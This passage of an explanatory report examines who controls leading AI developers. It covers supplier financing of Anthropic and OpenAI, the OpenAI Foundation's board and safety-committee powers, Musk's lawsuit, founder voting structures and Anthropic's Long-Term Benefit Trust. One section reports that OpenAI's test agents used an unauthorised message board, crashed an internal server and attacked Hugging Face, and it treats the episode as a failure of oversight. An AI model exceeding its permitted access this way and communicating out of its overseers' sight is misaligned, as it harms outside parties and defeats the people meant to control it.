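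The cap must therefore be based on a larger total. That total probably includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as employees' awards and the shares Amazon would receive for its remaining notes. 1.94 billion shares would be 12% of a total of about 16.2 billion. At $83 a share, Fortune's $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic implies an even larger total of about 18 billion shares, so this explanation is plausible.

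Converting all its notes would give Amazon 23.6% of Anthropic. The notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on when Amazon made the loan (Technopolis News, *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO*, 2026). Because Amazon can lift the cap on its stake itself, the cap gives Anthropic little protection, and much less than Amazon's lack of votes does.

Non-voting shares also affect what the public can see. Anthropic's prospectus defines its principal holders by voting shares, so its sections on dealings with related parties do not cover Amazon and Google. Cape Fear Advisors counted 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and data-centre hosts, and found that both sides named each other in their filings in only four. Alphabet, for example, disclosed a large commitment from "a private company".

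### Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

Under its first agreement with OpenAI, in 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion and received a claim on profits. It also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and gained the right to license its technology. The licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI.

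This exclusion, known as the AGI clause, gave OpenAI's nonprofit board some protection against Microsoft, the company's main investor. Microsoft would have no right to AGI if OpenAI built it. But the protection depended on a vague definition of AGI, and Microsoft had good reason to dispute an early declaration that OpenAI had achieved it. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, which defined AGI as systems capable of producing about $100 billion in profits.

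Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run until 2032 and include models built after any such declaration. OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new compute. Other companies could still connect their own software to OpenAI's models only through Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.

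The exclusivity and the AGI clause ended in April 2026. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032, but OpenAI can now license the same technology to others and sell its products through any cloud. OpenAI's revenue-share payments continue until 2030 regardless of its technical progress, up to a fixed total.

Microsoft gave up its control over where OpenAI could sell, which had given it more day-to-day influence than its minority stake. OpenAI's board gave up the power to end Microsoft's access by declaring that OpenAI had built AGI. In 2019 OpenAI depended on Microsoft for both money and computing power, but by 2026 it could get them from several companies, which made exclusivity harder for Microsoft to defend.

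Amazon, one of the alternatives, agreed in February 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, most of it conditional. OpenAI agreed to buy a further $100 billion of Amazon's cloud services over eight years and to use Amazon's own chips. Nvidia signed a letter of intent in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed Nvidia chips, but eventually agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI shares instead. AMD, by contrast, gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing, in stages, as OpenAI installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises.

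The sums reported for such deals can be far larger than those in the contracts that follow. Press reports in July 2026 put Nvidia's financing for OpenAI at $600 billion, according to Francis in *Is there an AI bubble?*, a website that tracks the industry's deals. The contract signed in August was a guarantee of $105 billion. Nvidia would have to pay only if the borrower didn't, so it may never pay anything, but it could still lose a great deal.

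### How circular the money is

Nvidia has attracted the most criticism. Francis found that Nvidia's stakes in its customers were worth $99 billion in July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year earlier and slightly more than its revenue for the quarter. Foroohar (2026) asked in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy* what would happen if Nvidia's "Jenga tower" of vendor financing collapsed.

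In *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) extended the criticism to Amazon and Google. He argued that a substantial part of what Anthropic pays the two companies comes from them, either directly or through the confidence their investments gave other investors. He accepted that there is nothing wrong with a large company investing in a promising customer.

Suppliers' investments can directly fund only part of Anthropic's spending with them. Amazon and Google have put about $51 billion into Anthropic, including Google's purchase at the IPO, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $231 billion with them. Even if all that money went back to them under those commitments, it would cover only 22% of the total. If Anthropic also drew the remaining $25 billion of conditional financing, the share would rise to about a third. Broadcom's notes could likewise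 pay about a third of its lease. The rest has to come from customers, other investors or lenders.

Customers already cover much of Anthropic's spending. According to Zinner, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, but only 55% of a much larger revenue in the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised before the IPO. It is hard to argue that Anthropic depends on its suppliers' investments to pay its bills today.

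Vendor financing is also common in other industries. Car makers lend to their buyers, and aircraft makers help airlines finance new planes. It works well if the customer earns enough from the product to repay the debt. In the late 1990s Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, lent heavily to young telecoms companies to buy its products. When many of them went bankrupt, Lucent lost both the money it had lent them and their future business. Its earlier revenue was real, but it was more than its customers could afford.

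AI suppliers face the same danger, particularly if the heavy payments due from late 2027 arrive before enough revenue does. KSL quoted Robert Leitao, a managing partner at the bank Rothschild & Co, who called the financing "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies. A supplier that is also a shareholder and lender would lose in all three roles. The charge of circularity is therefore a weak explanation of Anthropic's current revenue, but a much stronger warning about how losses would spread. OpenAI has published no comparable accounts, so outsiders can't check its position in the same way.

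### What suppliers can influence without votes

The financing conditions described above depend on revenue, compute contracts and the delivery of chips, not on how Anthropic designs, tests or releases a model. A revenue target could still affect a release. If Anthropic held back a powerful model because of safety concerns, it might miss the target and Google could defer its money. Anthropic could easily afford the delay, since only $10 billion is left under that agreement and the company has well over $200 billion in cash after the IPO. A smaller developer with little cash might feel forced to release the model.

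Suppliers may have more influence through distribution and capacity. Between January and September 2026, about 44% of Anthropic's revenue came through the cloud companies' online marketplaces, compared with 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The marketplaces bill customers and keep a fee. Lichtenberg reported from the prospectus that the arrangements also let the cloud companies, which sell their own competing models, see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. Anthropic warned that they might put their own need for compute, or that of its competitors, ahead of its orders, but did not report that this had happened.

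In the public versions of the contracts, Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out chip prices, the amounts of capacity behind Amazon's milestones and several of the prices at which notes convert into shares. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell how hard the milestones are to meet, or whether Anthropic gets better terms from suppliers that own part of it.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its legal powers to obtain internal documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff report of January 2025 found that the cloud companies had gained shares and rights to revenue, and in some cases rights to be consulted, to exercise control or to demand exclusivity. The agreements also required the developers to spend much of the money invested in them on the investor's cloud services. Staff warned that such partnerships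 could make it harder for other developers to get compute and skilled engineers, make switching suppliers more expensive, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers' technology and business. The report did not conclude that any company had broken the law.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered whether it could investigate the partnerships as mergers. It decided in November 2024 that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. Amazon's partnership with Anthropic fell outside the CMA's powers because the companies' UK business was below the legal thresholds. In March 2025, the CMA decided that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI's policy since 2019 but had not since gained control, so there was no new merger to review. As part of its case over Google's search monopoly, the US Department of Justice asked a court to make Google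 sell its stakes in AI companies. It dropped that demand in March 2025, citing the risk of unintended consequences.

All these decisions came before the 2026 contracts, in which Anthropic promised its suppliers far more money. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry as its chair, told Axios in November 2026 that the cloud companies' stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. A merger review wouldn't necessarily resolve these conflicts, because it examines whether one company has gained influence or control over another, and a supplier could delay a rival's chips without having either.

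## OpenAI and its controlling nonprofit

The OpenAI Foundation has the right to appoint OpenAI's whole board because it holds all of the company's Class N shares. This arrangement dates from October 2025. OpenAI's leaders had first proposed ending the nonprofit's control, but changed the plan after pressure from two state attorneys general.

### From donations to capped profits

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so OpenAI relied on donations, including $38 million from Musk over several years. By 2017 the founders had decided they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk wanted control, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018.

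OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019. Investors and employees could receive profits only up to a cap, which for the earliest investors was 100 times their investment. Any profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board also ran the company, and investors had no vote on who sat on it.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Senior staff had complained about Altman's honesty and his handling of safety. Microsoft had invested or promised $13 billion by then, but had no board seat and learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

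The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make anyone else stay. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and they stood to lose the proceeds if the company collapsed. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and owned the computers it ran on, so with those employees it could have rebuilt much of the company.

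Altman returned on 22 November. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair. A law firm then reviewed the episode for the new board. The firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, according to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024. Altman rejoined the board that month.

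### How the nonprofit kept control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run the business by itself. The nonprofit would hold a minority stake and pay for charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already begun a review that October, when news of the plan appeared. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that her office represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, in OpenAI's case all of humanity. Jennings hired a financial adviser and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises charitable assets in his state.

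In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, but ten days later it told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

The reorganisation took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company. Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors had 47%. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion. The Foundation also received a warrant entitling it to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold over 15 years.

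Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compared this outcome with the earlier structure and the abandoned plan. The main differences are as follows.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the company | Nonprofit's board ran it | Nonprofit would be a minority shareholder | Nonprofit appoints the board and can halt releases |
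| Mission and profit | Mission came first | Directors would at best balance the two | Mission comes first on safety and security; directors balance the two elsewhere |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, by a 2023 report, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, about 9% to 19% | 26%, plus the warrant |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right | No special right |

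The nonprofit gave up its direct management of the company and its claim on profits above the caps in return for a far larger ordinary stake. Outsiders can't tell whether the exchange was fair, because OpenAI has not published the full details of the caps or the number of shares the warrant would bring. The old claim would have paid most if OpenAI had become enormously profitable, the situation its founders designed the caps for.

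### The Foundation's legal powers

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, sets out most of the Foundation's powers. The Foundation can appoint directors for as long as it holds the Class N shares. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets, issue more Class N shares or give other shares a vote in electing directors. It doesn't need approval to give that vote to Class B shares, a class of ordinary stock.

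The Foundation can also remove directors, but Not For Private Gain found that the company's charter lets shareholders do so too, by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board this way in any twelve months, and the Foundation chooses the replacements.

The nonprofit's most specific power belongs to its Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds. The company agreed to sign a contract that gives the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors get. Neither the contract nor the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority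 is public, so outsiders don't know which decisions count as safety and security.

The attorneys general also obtained several promises about supervision:

- The company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- Its senior managers must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year.
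- Within a year of the reorganisation, the Foundation must have a second director, besides Kolter, who does not sit on the company's board.
- The company must give the Foundation reasonable access to its staff, research and models without charge. If they disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides.
- The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a serious reduction in its Class N rights.

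The memorandum leaves it to the Foundation's board to decide whether to give up the Class N shares. An attorney general would receive notice but could not veto the decision, and one who objected would have about three weeks to change the directors' minds or go to court.

### What dilution changes

If OpenAI sells new shares and the Foundation buys none, the Foundation's new percentage is:

old percentage × (1 − new money ÷ value after the sale)

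Suppose OpenAI sold $122 billion of new shares at a value of $852 billion after the sale, and neither the Foundation nor Microsoft bought any. The new shares would make up 14.3% of the company, so the Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to about 22.3% and Microsoft's from 27% to about 23.1%. Actual stakes could differ from these calculations because some of the money in OpenAI's March 2026 round was conditional and OpenAI also issues shares to its employees. The stakes reported for 2026 are close, at about 22.5% for the Foundation and 23.3% for Microsoft.

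Dilution doesn't affect the Class N shares. The Foundation could sell most of its ordinary shares to pay for grants and still choose the whole board.

A smaller Foundation stake makes it slightly easier for other shareholders to remove a director, which takes a two-thirds majority. If each ordinary share has one vote, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would have taken about 90% of the other shareholders' votes when the Foundation had 26%. At 22.5%, it takes 86% of them, and if the Foundation fell to 10%, it would take 74%. For now, it would also require Microsoft's support, because the remaining shareholders together have only about 54% of all votes.

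If OpenAI's planned IPO included shares with a vote on directors, the company would generally need the Foundation's written approval. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N rights and the safety committee's contract will remain in force after the listing.

### A charity with $167 billion in shares

The Foundation had about $14 million at the start of 2025. By the end of the year it held about $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, according to a tax filing that The New York Times obtained. Its $167 billion total made it the largest US charity by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation (Slashdot, *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion*, 2026, quoting The New York Times).

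The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. That was 0.02% of its year-end assets, an unfair comparison because it received nearly all of those assets in the last weeks of October. Its giving has since increased. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reported in December that the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grants over the previous eight months and had paid out several hundred million.

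Even $1 billion is about 0.6% of the Foundation's assets. American law requires private foundations to distribute roughly 5% a year, which would be more than $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation. It has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but has not set a deadline. Most of its wealth is in shares that don't yet trade on a stock exchange, which is one reason for it to spend slowly.

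This wealth also creates a conflict of interest. If the safety committee holds back a profitable model, the shares that pay for the Foundation's grants may lose value. Not For Private Gain raised particular concern about the warrant, because the Foundation benefits from it only if OpenAI grows fast enough to meet a deadline.

### Musk's lawsuit

In 2024 Musk, who by then owned a competing developer, sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He accused them of abandoning the charity's purpose and enriching themselves, and also sued Microsoft for allegedly helping them. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had come with no conditions, that he had supported a for-profit arm himself, and that he was trying to harm a competitor.

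The court narrowed the case before trial. In an April 2026 filing, OpenAI (2026) counted 26 original claims, four of which were due to go to trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had dismissed three claims that Musk brought on the nonprofit's behalf, because he had no standing to seek remedies for it. When the jury deliberated, it had two claims to decide, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*).

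Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to hand up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

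Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the judge expected an appeal to be difficult because whether he had sued too late was a question of fact. Appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Musk also has antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. In July he won an order that could lead the court to consider them, although the judge had been sceptical (Swift and Wilts, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, 2026).

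The ruling on standing matters for the Foundation's control of OpenAI whatever happens to the appeal. If someone who donated $38 million can't sue on the nonprofit's behalf, members of the public probably can't either. The attorneys general are the main outsiders who can make the Foundation's directors use their powers.

### Control on paper and in practice

The best evidence that the Foundation's control is real is that its safety committee has used it. The committee formally requested two delays, and Kolter testified at Musk's trial that its questions had also held up other models before their final review. He said the company had not resisted. The Foundation's powers are also in a signed agreement that California can enforce in court, and the attorneys general have already made OpenAI change its plans.

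Critics who call the Foundation's control nominal point to the overlap between the two boards. As of September 2026, every director of the Foundation except Kolter was also a director of the company, so when the Foundation's board judges the company's directors, its members are mostly judging themselves. Not For Private Gain argued that if these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Class N shares just protect them from large investors such as Microsoft. It cited a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover by Musk.

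The overlap did not shrink in the following months. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer. In September, a month before the deadline, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not yet named the second director who would serve only the Foundation. It also found no chief executive at the Foundation and no sign of staff assigned to oversee the company. At Musk's trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

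The events of November 2023 support both sides. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, without asking OpenAI's investors, which showed that the board's legal power was real. But it had to take him back five days later because employees could leave for Microsoft. The Foundation would face a similar problem if it tried to dismiss Altman today, since several rivals would be eager to recruit OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees.

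Delaying a release is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive and is unlikely to make employees resign in large numbers. The safety committee's narrow power may therefore be more useful in practice than the old board's broad one. Kolter's testimony is consistent with this, but outsiders don't know how long the delays lasted or how they affected the business, so they can't tell whether the company gave up anything important.

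The Hugging Face incident was a harder test, because much of the danger arose before any model was ready for release. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events from OpenAI's disclosures. OpenAI's agents began using an unauthorised message board in May. On 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to a test of the agents but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber tests three days later. After the agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

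OpenAI put the safety committee in charge of overseeing the investigation that followed. The company has not disclosed whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings. The committee either knew and failed to stop the tests in time, or did not know when it mattered, despite its right to information. Either would be a serious weakness in a body of part-time directors with no known staff of their own.

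The Foundation can probably stop a release that its committee considers unsafe. There is much less evidence that it would notice a danger inside the company early enough, or that directors who sit on both boards would overrule Altman when doing so had serious downsides. No such conflict has become public since 2023. OpenAI could use its first annual public report, due around the end of October 2026, to explain when and why the committee has intervened, but it had not published the report as of September.

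## Founder control at Anthropic, SpaceX, Meta and Google

A nonprofit chooses OpenAI's directors, but founders choose them at SpaceX, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, because one or two people hold most of the votes at each company. Anthropic's seven founders also control the general shareholder vote, but a separate trust elects most of the board.

### Ten votes a share

Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin all use the same method. Their companies sell the public shares with one vote each, while the founders' own shares carry ten. Suppose a fraction *f* of a company's shares has ten votes each and the rest have one. Out of *N* shares, the ten-vote shares have 10*fN* votes and the others have (1 − *f*)*N*, for a total of (9*f* + 1)*N*. The ten-vote shares therefore hold this part of the vote:

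10*f* ÷ (9*f* + 1)

This equals one half when *f* is 1/11, so a founder whose ten-vote shares make up just over 9.1% of the company can outvote everyone else. With 20% of the shares, the founder would have 71% of the votes.

In 2025 about 343 million of Meta's 2.52 billion shares carried ten votes each, so *f* was about 13.6%. Zuckerberg owned nearly all of them, which gave him about 61% of the votes. Alphabet also has a class of shares with no votes, which the calculation excludes. In early 2025 about 13% of its voting shares had ten votes each, and together they held 60% of the vote. Page and Brin owned roughly seven-eighths of the ten-vote shares, giving them about 52% of the vote.

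Musk has a larger majority. According to SpaceX's pre-IPO filing in May 2026, he held 85.1% of the votes. If all of those votes came from ten-vote shares, those shares would make up about 36% of the company. The IPO is unlikely to have changed his position much. If the new one-vote shares made up 5% of the enlarged company, he would still have about 84% of the votes.

Issuing new shares can dilute a founder's ten-vote shares, but it takes a great many to threaten the founder's majority. In October 2026, KSL published *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, alongside news that Meta was considering a record $95 billion share sale to pay for AI. At $600 a share, Meta would issue about 158 million new shares. If each had one vote, Zuckerberg's voting power would fall from 61% to 59.5%. To reduce it to 50%, Meta would have to issue about 1.25 billion new shares, equal to half the number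 it has now.

Founders are more likely to lose control by selling or giving away their own shares, because a ten-vote share normally becomes a one-vote share when transferred. In 2016 Facebook (now Meta) planned to issue non-voting shares so that Zuckerberg could give away most of his wealth while keeping his majority of the votes. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in 2017. Google had already created non-voting shares in 2014, which let it pay employees in stock without diluting its founders' votes.

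A majority holder can also reorganise a developer with little resistance. In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI with its own shares, in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. xAI's shareholders therefore received about a fifth of the combined company, which also runs SpaceX's rocket and satellite business. Musk controlled both companies, so the price was not negotiated between independent companies. He had founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, with a stated public mission, but it had dropped that status by May 2024, as CNBC later reported.

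### Anthropic's five share classes

Anthropic calls its structure "novel" in its prospectus. It has five classes of common stock, and three of them exist only to assign votes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly suppliers, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes, the same as Class A |
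| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes most directors, with no general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Founder LLC, the company that holds the Class F share, has seven members: Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. Ben Mann has worked at Anthropic since it began in January 2021, and Anthropic still describes him as a co-founder, but he has no say over the share. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) traced his exclusion to a footnote on page 248 of the prospectus.

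Four of the seven founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share, so no single founder controls it. If they can't agree, its votes follow those of the Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg. For example, if Class A holders split 60 to 40 on a proposal, the Class F votes would split the same way, and the public would in effect decide.

When the founders agree, nobody can outvote them, as Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Class A holders will usually be unable to change the result of a vote. The founders' share of the general vote is also higher than 50.1%, because each owns about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up about a tenth of the company. Once Amazon's and Google's non-voting stock is excluded, these shares add about seven percentage points, bringing the founders' total to roughly 57%.

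Share sales can dilute ten-vote shares but not the Class F share, and the founders can give away most of their wealth without weakening it. Each has pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic shares, which would reduce the founders' combined stake to about 2% of the company. Lichtenberg found that a founder could give up as much as 98% of their shares and still help decide how Class F votes. If all seven did so, they would control the general vote with about 0.2% of the company's stock.

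A founder may also keep influence over donated shares. Among the contracts filed with the prospectus, Rijo found two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei, the chief executive, vote the shares of two charities. Anthropic has separately put 846.8 million shares in its own Public Benefit Fund, but these are Class N shares, which have no general vote.

The Class F share disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days. Founders can name successors in order of preference and keep the names confidential, so public shareholders may not know who would succeed a founder. Zuckerberg has a similar right. Facebook's 2012 prospectus warned that on his death, control of the company could pass to a successor he had chosen.

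Once Class F is gone, Class A shareholders will have the whole general vote, but they still won't be able to replace the board quickly. KSL reported that the directors will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Companies once commonly used such staggered terms to discourage hostile takeovers, because a buyer has to win elections in more than one year. Even a buyer of every Class A share would face the Trust, whose Class T share does not expire.

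### Who elects the seven directors

The general vote fills three of Anthropic's seven board seats, so in practice the founders choose those directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warned against adding the two powers together as if they were percentages of one vote, because winning every general vote would not fill any of the Trust's seats.

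The founders' three seats belong to the Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital. Before the IPO, common shareholders elected the Amodeis, and preferred shareholders elected Razavi. The Trust elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

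The Trust's fourth seat was empty when Anthropic filed for its IPO. Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, had left it in May, and the Trust had not replaced him by late October. The Trust had not filled all four seats until April, when it appointed Narasimhan, so they were all occupied for a few weeks at most. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the chief executive could break a tied board vote under the charter then in force. With three Trust appointees and three other directors on the board, Dario Amodei could have decided a vote that split along those lines.

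According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relayed a TechCrunch report, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the candidate the Trust chooses for one of the Trust's four seats and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. It can do the same if the Trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct.

The committee's membership makes this rule more important. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose a company's board candidates, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has most of the power to elect directors. Rijo (2026) explained in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* that Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust. KSL reported that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. The Trust's voting power therefore allows a founder to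 sit on the committee that can challenge one of the Trust's choices.

In effect, the founders have three seats, the Trust can freely fill three, and employees may settle a dispute over the seventh. If the Trust wanted the board to dismiss Dario Amodei and the director in the seventh seat refused, the Trust could try to remove that director, but the committee could send the matter to the employees. OpenAI's employees overwhelmingly supported their chief executive in November 2023, and Anthropic's might do the same.

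Mowshowitz read the prospectus as letting founders and employees together overrule the Trust, and he expects the Trust to take charge only after enough founders have left. The employees who vote are those who have stayed at the company. Rijo found that employees lose their Class E shares if they join a competitor.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Trust in 2023 because it thought being a public benefit corporation was not enough. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic argued that this status doesn't make directors accountable to anyone except shareholders. The Trust was supposed to make them accountable to others as well by letting people with no financial interest in the company choose directors.

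The Trust has places for five trustees, who hold no Anthropic shares. According to Zinner, existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them indefinitely. Shareholders and employees have no vote on trustees.

Four places on the Trust were filled at the time of the IPO. Neil "Buddy" Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. Another trustee, Richard Fontaine, is the head of a think tank on national security, the Center for a New American Security. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that Ben Bernanke, the economist who led the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, had joined. The Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

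None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety, although the prospectus lists it first among the Trust's intended areas of expertise. Mowshowitz said the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Paul Christiano, one of its first trustees, is an AI safety researcher. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Christiano left the Trust in 2024 and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. He is one of two Foundation directors who aren't also directors of the OpenAI company, though he attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. By contrast, none of the trustees of Anthropic's Trust sits on Anthropic's board.

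Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the Trust can stop company decisions. But Popular AI found that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Both descriptions could be accurate if the Trust acts through the directors it elects. According to loops, the charter in force before the IPO required Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Notice would give the trustees time to ask their directors to object, or to replace those directors.

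How secure these powers are depends on who can change them. Anthropic described three routes in 2023, in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023):

- The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect most of the board.
- A supermajority of shareholders could make a change without the trustees' consent. The size of the required supermajority would grow over time.

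Anthropic called the third route a failsafe against the trustees, but critics saw it as the main weakness. Anthropic had not published the terms, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warned that shareholders might be able to override the Trust easily. The post also pointed out that the Trust has to be able to act against people with enormous financial incentives, and that OpenAI's experience had shown how much real power can differ from what a company's documents say.

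Before the IPO, Anthropic's charter gave shareholders no way to bypass the Trust. Class T shares could become ordinary shares only with the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes. Any power to dissolve the Trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, as loops reasoned in early October while urging Anthropic to publish it. Anthropic filed the agreement with its prospectus later that month. This resolves the complaint about secrecy but not the one about how the trustees would behave under pressure.

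The Class F share may have made the Trust harder for outside investors to remove. If Founder LLC's votes count towards the supermajority, outside investors can't reach that threshold without the founders. Stokel-Walker judged the whole structure very hard to change, because several parties would have to agree. KSL added that even if someone not committed to the mission obtained the Class T share, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

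### The case for founder control

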